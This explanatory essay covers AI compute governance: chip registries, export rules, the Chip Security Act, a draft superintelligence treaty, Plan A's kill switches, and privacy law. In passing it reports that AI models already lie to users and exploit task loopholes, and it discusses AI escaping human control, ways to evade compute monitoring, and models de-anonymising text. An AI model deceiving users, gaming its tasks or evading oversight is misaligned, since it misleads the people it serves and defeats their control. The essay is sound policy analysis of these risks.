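# Compute monitoring, privacy and catastrophic AI risk: when heavy-handed measures are justified

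## What compute monitoring collects and what the law now requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on specialised chips, which data centres hold by the thousand. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. "Compute" means the processing power these chips supply, or the chips themselves. Compute monitoring is any arrangement by which an authority learns who holds AI chips, where they are or what they compute. In a mild form, a company tells a regulator how much processing power went into a new model. In stronger forms, officials read what people type into a chatbot, or a government can shut down a data centre in another country.

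Much of the existing US law grew out of rivalry with China and aims to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. The case for going further rests largely on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause this, either because someone uses it to build weapons or because its developers lose control of it. An authority that shared this fear would want to find a dangerous project before its developers finished, and chips are the part of a project that outsiders can most easily see. Critics answer that monitoring also invades the privacy of people who pose no threat and concentrates power in whoever runs it.

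### Why chips are a point of control

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of internal numbers that make up a model until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's scale is usually measured by the total FLOP used to train it, which laws express in powers of ten. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 H100s about three months. Because data centres mix different kinds of chips, analysts measure their total capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

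*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why governments can regulate AI through its chips. Its nineteen authors include OpenAI staff and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost and send them across a border in minutes. Chips are physical objects, and the paper attributes four useful properties to them. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell them or a cloud company can cut off a customer. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of firms dominate the most important steps of the supply chain, which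 are chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Monitoring compute matters largely because good models need a lot of it. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Performance has risen predictably with compute, so a government that can see the largest clusters can also see where the most capable models are trained.

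Control through compute has known weaknesses, which the same three researchers list. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Some specialised models also need relatively little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. The researchers reply that the very best models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, for as long as scaling up keeps improving models. That answer holds if only the most capable models are dangerous. It helps much less with an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as competent help with a biological weapon, because the cluster needed to reach that level shrinks every year.

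### Six steps of intrusiveness

Proposals for compute monitoring differ greatly in what and whom they expose. The scale below ranks them roughly, from disclosing a single number about a company to giving outsiders control of its machines.

1. A developer reports its total training compute. The authority learns the company's name and how many FLOP went into a model. The report contains nothing about customers or users. The figure still has commercial value, since a rival could work out from it something of the company's spending and plans.

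2. A cloud provider identifies its customers and reports large jobs. Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, and a know-your-customer check, a duty that banks have long had, obliges the seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is. The authority learns which organisations rent a lot of capacity and, roughly, when. Heim and colleagues think that such checks would put almost no privacy burden on consumers if they covered only direct purchasers of large amounts of compute. A person who opens a chatbot rents no cluster and would not appear in the records.

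3. A registry records chips' owners and locations. The authority can see who has accumulated how much, and can notice when a shipment goes missing. It learns nothing about what the chips do. The people and bodies exposed are the owners, which at a high threshold means large firms and governments, and at a low one would include university laboratories and hobbyists.

4. Sensors or telemetry classify workloads. A workload is a job that someone runs on chips, such as training a model or answering users' questions, and the aim at this step is to tell one sort from another without reading its contents. Heim and colleagues describe the signals that data-centre operators already have: how many chips a customer uses, of what type, at what hours, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. A cluster serving the public exchanges data with it constantly, while a training cluster mostly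 reads data stored nearby. The authority now learns something about the conduct of every customer on the monitored machines, including all those whose jobs are lawful, and it may draw the wrong conclusion from a pattern.

5. Inspectors can read code, data or users' queries. This step opens the contents. Reading a developer's source code exposes trade secrets. Training data may hold personal information about people who have never heard of the developer. Queries expose the users themselves, with their medical worries, legal troubles, drafts and confessions, and a popular model has hundreds of millions of users.

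6. An outside party can halt chips. Here the authority gains control over the machines, with or without knowledge of what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would let someone enforce rules remotely, and arrangements under which several parties must agree before a risky training run can start. Heim and colleagues compare such a shared switch to permissive action links, the locks that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon alone. They call the idea speculative. The people affected are everyone who depends on the chips, from the developer to a hospital that uses its model.

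The order is only rough, because the number of people a measure affects matters as well as how deeply it intrudes. A registry of every graphics card in private homes would affect more people than sensors in ten giant data centres. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues put the exclusion of small-scale computing first among their recommended safeguards. Step 5 covers a particularly wide range, from an engineer who examines one company's code under a confidentiality agreement to an agency that searches the public's conversations. The two have little in common except that both read contents.

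### Duties on developers and cloud providers

The United States tried the lower steps first. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as Heim and colleagues describe, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level no developer had yet reached. Companies also had to disclose the location and capacity of clusters above roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which amounts to a small registry. In January 2024 the Commerce Department issued a draft rule at step 2. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that might assist malicious hacking.

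The department had not finalized that rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the federal reporting duty for developers. It had less effect on the cloud proposal's identity checks, because they were also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

The European Union has gone further at step 1. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, record the compute used, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later. In March 2024 Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above the threshold. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more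 models each year, whether or not the added models are among the most dangerous, so Heim and colleagues want legislators to require regular reviews.

The Act also contains a limited form of step 5. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it may demand access to the model, including its source code. This power over a developer and its product is very different from a power to read users' conversations, but it shows that a legislature can accept inspection of contents when the subject is a company's model.

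Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or have begun a run of that size. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law uses compute to determine which developers it covers but doesn't require them to report the figure, so it sits slightly below step 1.

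### Conditions on chips that go abroad

American export controls reach steps 2 and 3, mainly for foreign buyers. Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case if the exporter accepts certain conditions. The Chinese recipient must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must supply a list of remote end users that are located, or have their ultimate parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places. A testing laboratory in the United States must confirm, usually by sampling, that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

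These terms reveal much about who will use the chips and where, but nothing about the jobs they will run. The laboratory examines hardware before shipment and never sees a workload. The number of parties involved is also small, since the bureau expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington was still allowing H200 sales on this basis in early December.

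A further rule addresses companies that have no chips of their own and rent them in a third country. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop customers from using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments. The rule has applied since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that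 the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, with a limit of 12 million across one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent efficiency, such a cluster would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, and more than ten years to reach California's. The American limit therefore affects customers far smaller than the developers of leading models. To stay within it, an operator has to know where each sizeable customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and keep a running total of the capacity those customers use. In practice this is step 2, and the law enforces it through the supply of chips.

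### The Chip Security Act

The most important pending measure in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the policy group American Compass. Supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators released the combined text on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll that relays the South China Morning Post, lists the Act among three chip bills in that text. The Act was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to take up the package, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

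The version Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the design in detail, though negotiators may have altered it since. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to provide a reliable check on whether smugglers have diverted them. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a periodic statement by a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for, or an exchange of signals between the chip and a server at a known location, timed to estimate the distance between them. The department could also record each chip's location and current end user, and compel designers, sellers and shippers to supply that information.

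That is a registry, step 3 on the scale, and the audits do not change the classification because the auditor counts chips and does not inspect the code on them. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits may be too weak even for counting. Rehman notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" visits but does not require surprise ones, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditor arrived.

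The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected on other grounds in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

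Huizenga's text also addresses the higher steps, mostly without requiring them. Nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nor does anything direct it to impose hardware changes for location checks or apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. This wording is weaker than a prohibition. The amendment also orders yearly studies of stronger mechanisms, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, and lets the department require such mechanisms later, though it must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The department could stay at step 3 indefinitely, but it would have at least an argument for moving up.

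### Why the dispute centres on steps 4 to 6

All these measures place duties on companies (developers, exporters, cloud providers and data-centre operators). None of the required reports includes ordinary chatbot users. Courts can order a company to hand over a particular person's data, within constitutional limits, but that power predates AI and works case by case. Apart from the Commission's access to models under the EU Act, none of the measures lets an authority classify workloads, read contents or halt chips.

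People who fear a catastrophe have reason to find this insufficient. Step 1 relies on the developer to tell the truth. A customer can get round step 2 by splitting a large job among several providers so that each part falls below the threshold. Even a perfect registry would show only that a company owns 50,000 chips in a certain building, not whether they are analysing medical scans or training a model that the law forbids. An authority begins to learn what the chips are doing only at step 4, and it can stop them quickly only at step 6.

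The researchers who made the case for compute as a point of control are wary of these steps. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Among the main dangers, they name threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive versions could entrench authoritarian regimes, and they write that "some things are better ungoverned." They would normally have the law punish harm only after it occurs, but they make an exception for harm too large for anyone to compensate for, and catastrophic risk is one of their two examples.

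## The case for strong controls when extinction is possible

Punishing harm after it occurs works only if someone survives to do it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what governments would have to do if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city or civilisation. His main examples are bombs and pathogens, and AI is only one of several technologies he thinks might raise the problem. People who now propose strong controls on AI chips argue along similar lines, but they believe AI is the technology to fear.

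### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Technologies can't be un-invented, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since it has never been especially careful about what it invents.

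Bostrom's thought experiment starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled researchers would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out. Officials could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the authorities would resort to paid informers, police raids on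 homes and continuous digital monitoring. That is his optimistic scenario. In his pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing highly illegal acts, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when cooperation conflicts with their vital interests, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom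 sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of that size could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention.

Bostrom argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Secrecy can at best delay a dangerous discovery, because someone else will make it. Restricting materials works only if they are rare, which glass and metal are not. The remaining option is "preventive policing", in which the state watches everyone closely enough to intercept an attack while someone is still preparing it. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers look into anything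 suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would do little about weapons that states themselves have reason to use, and for those he looks to a global authority able to enforce agreements.

Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build such a system if it waited until the danger was plain, since building it takes many years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. The government could instead build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that even a standby system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", makes oppression more likely, but he thinks the risk might still be worth accepting.

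His conclusion is more guarded than the panopticon example implies. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives a reason for stronger surveillance, but other considerations may outweigh it, and he says almost nothing about the case against because he considers it well known. He would start with partial measures in the most dangerous fields. For biotechnology, he suggests tracking key materials, know-your-customer checks by suppliers, and monitoring scientists inside certain laboratories.

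Monitoring AI chips is a partial measure of this kind. Advanced AI today resembles the real atomic bomb more than the imagined one, because a key ingredient is expensive and comes from a few factories. A government can therefore monitor the chips without monitoring the whole population. But this works only while dangerous systems need a great deal of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.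 Advocates of strong controls therefore see tight control of a few thousand buildings now as a way to avoid a later choice between catastrophe and something like the panopticon.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their argument for a ban does not depend on the institute's certainty. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

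They also expect developers to fail. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can inspect the resulting numbers and say with confidence what the model will pursue in a new situation. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. The harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake, so a developer who waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late.

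The draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto over its decisions. It would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needed, possibly for decades. Its numbers are the drafters' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
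| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Officials examine the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025, including R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable by the time a treaty comes into force.

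The rules for hardware follow from the training limits. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many. At a realistic but optimistic pace, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller, unregistered set could therefore break the reporting rule, but breaking the ban would be impractical. Owners of smaller sets could keep them at home as long as they did not link them together, rotate them between sites to evade monitoring or use them for prohibited training.

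Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and obtain approval before moving any chips. This is step 3 on the scale of intrusiveness, at a threshold nearly fifty times lower than the limit in the American remote-access rule. Enforcement would also be harder for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

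Inspectors at the declared sites would continuously check whether chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun jobs the operator had declared to see whether the results matched. These checks are step 4, and examining code and training data in advance is a form of step 5. The permitted methods also include remote deactivation by the coalition's executive council, which is step 6. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

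The agreement's most far-reaching part falls outside the scale, because it applies to researchers and their ideas. States would restrict work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that could escape monitoring, and on better AI chips. If the coalition banned a topic outright, states would have to prevent funding, teaching and publication on it as well as experiments. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 relevant technical staff, few enough to track. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but note that American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

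Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it because a limit on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. The reasoning is sound given their premises. If a fixed level of ability is dangerous and the compute needed to reach it keeps shrinking, a government must eventually restrict the research, lower the threshold until it covers ordinary people's computers, or let the controls lapse. The case for the research ban therefore depends heavily on how long the controls have to last.

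### Plan A

In July 2026 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published a design that assumes a shorter period. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes year by year how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call the policy Plan A because they are recommending it, not predicting it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips through sales records, and the planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's later *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian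 Surveillance State*, also by Alexander, says that factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to prove that they were well protected against hackers.

So far this is a registry with licensing. Data centres that train models would also have to enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. These measures cover steps 1 and 4. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded the same month, Kokotajlo describes a broader duty of "total research transparency". Companies would publish how they design and train their models and what techniques they use to keep them safe, but customers' conversations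 would remain private. He argues that publication would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let the public learn what values a company had trained into its systems.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would suppress a discovery that made training cheaper, while Plan A, from Kokotajlo's group, would have the discoverer publish it. Publication spares scientists the interviews and the bans, and it lets companies in more countries catch up with the leaders. It also shortens the time that chip controls remain effective, because every country learns to do more with fewer chips. Alexander accepts this. Stopping all improvement in chips and algorithms, he writes, could require measures that look authoritarian, so the plan is to finish the most important safety work within a decade or two.

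Step 6, which is central to the plan, would eventually let each government use cryptographic software to halt work on the other's chips at any time, with cruder kill switches until the software was ready. This matters because compute would keep accumulating while the agreement slowed AI research. If the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than if nobody had paused. Disabling or destroying the new chips would return both countries to roughly where they started. The two countries could also put their data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland.

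The planners estimate that monitoring would be cheap, with the first verification equipment costing single-digit billions of dollars and later equipment adding between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Most of the drawbacks would not be financial. Companies would lose their research secrets and the option of releasing new open-weight models. The United States would give up much of its technical lead, and both countries would put some of their most valuable industrial property within reach of a rival. Any benefits of superintelligence would also come later, though Kokotajlo expects AI at about the level of the best human experts to bring very rapid economic growth in the meantime. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A, but recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

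### The comparison with controlled medicines

When critics called Plan A a global panopticon, Alexander replied that it was ordinary industrial regulation. He distinguishes the direct burden a rule places on the thing it regulates from the indirect harm that comes from enforcing it. For chips, he guesses that the direct burden would be a price rise of a few per cent, while the price of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. As an example of indirect harm, the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and the growth of violent cartels. Alexander argues that people who predict a surveillance state must be worried about indirect harm, but they have not explained why paperwork for chip factories would cause it.

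Alexander's counterexample is the American rules for medicines that can cause addiction, such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies must also show that they are secure. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander writes that he fills in the forms himself, and he finds the system extremely annoying. It causes missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people who don't make or use these drugs never notice the rules.

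Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. He bases this on three guesses: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). The burden rises a lot in all three, but their estimates of the current burden vary widely. The ranking also doesn't measure what the critics fear, which is the power that the rules would give to governments.

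The comparison with medicine rules works well for the chip registry, since the state already licenses and inspects factories. The medicine rules intrude on more people's privacy, because the prescription database records what each patient takes, whereas a chip registry like the one Plan A proposes would list companies and their data centres.

The comparison with drug regulation works less well for what happens after the sale. Drug inspectors do not monitor how people use the medicines they buy, but Plan A depends on continuing proof of what the chips are doing. Alexander's account of drug regulation also includes nothing like a switch that would let the Chinese government stop an American factory. Such a switch may be worth having, but it is an arms control measure, and the comparison with medicines gives no reason to think it would be harmless.

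The systems also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Society can tolerate some Adderall reaching people without prescriptions. Plan A can also tolerate some leakage. It assumes that China might hide 1.5 per cent of chips from inspectors, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues allow no such margin, because they think superintelligence must not be built anywhere, even once. The less leakage a regime can accept, the smaller the clusters its officers must look for, and the closer its enforcement comes to the raids and searches that Alexander associates with cocaine. His Adderall comparison therefore suits Plan A in its early years better than it suits the draft treaty, which sets its threshold at 16 chips.

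Plan A would not require a licence to own a laptop, although phones and laptops are the obvious place where chip control could reach ordinary people. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which nobody could assemble in secret. Small chips connected over the internet also waste much of their capacity waiting for data from one another. The largest successful training run spread over many places has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

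That reassurance is convincing for now and for frontier models, but it is weaker for an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level. If the compute required kept falling threefold each year for four years, a model as capable as today's leaders would need about an eightieth as much, or roughly 0.1 per cent of today's devices. Linking that many would still be a huge undertaking, but the margin would be shrinking quickly. Plan A provides for growth in the number of devices. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, as it would in the mid-2030s at present rates, governments might cap and tax it or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander counts this among the plan's drawbacks. For most people it would mean a more expensive phone, but no one would inspect what was on it.

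He also accuses the critics of inconsistency because, as far as he knows, none of the people warning about Plan A objected to the conditions the Trump administration put on chip sales in January 2026. The point has some merit, since those rules show that a government can demand a good deal of information about chips without frightening the public. But they cover only exports to China, whereas Plan A would apply similar duties to every large buyer in both countries and add the power to halt their chips.

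### Whether rival states would keep the deal

Even a light and well-designed inspection system may fail for political reasons. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can detect a broken promise but doesn't give a state a reason to keep its promises as technology, leaders and relative power change. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should stay ahead. Plan A attracts China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, so there may be no deal that both governments would sign.

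Friedman also denies that the system would work without trust. Each side would have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the body that settled disputes and the other side's first declaration of its chips. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Placing data centres where a rival can destroy them might also tempt one side to strike first during a false alarm. By Friedman's account, Plan A itself gives a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

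In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives three reasons for a state to want the deal, any one of which might be enough. AI systems may escape human control, a race could start a world war, and whoever controlled superintelligence could become a dictator, which should worry rival countries and almost everyone else in the winning one. He admits that China's leaders probably do not want such a deal today, because they take loss of control lightly and think time is on their side. He expects them to reconsider if they conclude that they will not catch up. He adds that alliances can shift quickly under threat, as they did when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and the Americans began working with Stalin.

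*If you can't trust then verify*, a post by a supporter of AI verification, points out that Washington and Moscow made verified nuclear deals for decades without trusting each other. But Alexander notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. He concludes that Plan A must do its work quickly. Engineers have at least partly addressed the narrower problem of trusting the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which no digital part needs to be trusted by both sides, because separate machines repeat and cross-check the computations while people watch the site. The design is still a proposal, and the supporter's post says that many pieces still need extensive work.

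The kill switches are the planners' best answer to Friedman because they affect incentives as well as detection. A state that left the agreement would lose the chips it had added since signing, so it would gain less by waiting for a stronger position and then defecting. The switches do not help get both states to sign in the first place. For that, the planners rely on a prediction that leaders will come to share their fears, and Friedman is right that Chinese officials could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

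Kokotajlo has since moved somewhat towards a gradual approach. He told 80,000 Hours that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The United States could then start without China's consent, but one objection is that it would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

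## The privacy and constitutional case against intrusive monitoring

Even if the United States and China kept such a deal, their inspectors would be checking machines that run other people's work. What the inspectors learned about those people would depend on which records they could see. A rival could tell from a usage log that a small drug company had tripled its computing budget, but not which disease it was working on. The company's training data would show that. Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article, that training data often contains identifiable or confidential information, particularly in health and finance. A university researcher's files might include thousands of patients' records.

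Compute monitoring exposes ordinary users mainly through inference, because whatever they type into an online AI system has to be processed on a chip. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring each training run. The exposure grows as people use AI for more personal tasks. An assistant that drafts someone's contracts, reads their email and books their medical appointments leaves a fuller record of their life than any one of those tasks would.

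Regulators also have more reason to look at inference than they used to, because developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a model that makes repeated attempts might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to gain an ability that requires 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. The smaller training run would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. To close that gap, regulators would have to monitor inference, which is when people submit their questions.

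AI also makes the resulting records easier to exploit. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post on government use of AI, cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified people who wrote anonymous text on a large scale. Removing names from a log therefore protects people less than it once did.

### When a cloud provider acts for the government

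The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so officials usually need a warrant to read private papers. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. If the company reports what it found, officials may look at the same material without a warrant. But a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes the government's agent, and its search must satisfy the amendment.

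The Supreme Court has given no clear test for telling these cases apart, so the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have written their own. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with officials. Lu finds the closest precedents in cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with digital fingerprints of known images, because no statute compelled the comparison. In another case, a brief statement from Facebook that it had "an independent business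 purpose" was enough to reach the same result.

A cloud provider could make the same argument about a customer who broke its acceptable-use rules. Lu thinks the argument would work if the law required the provider to report only what it already knew. It would be much less convincing if the law required the provider to examine training data. Cloud companies monitor how much capacity customers use, but there is no public sign that they study the contents of the models customers train. A provider that began doing so in response to a statute would struggle to show it had acted for private reasons.

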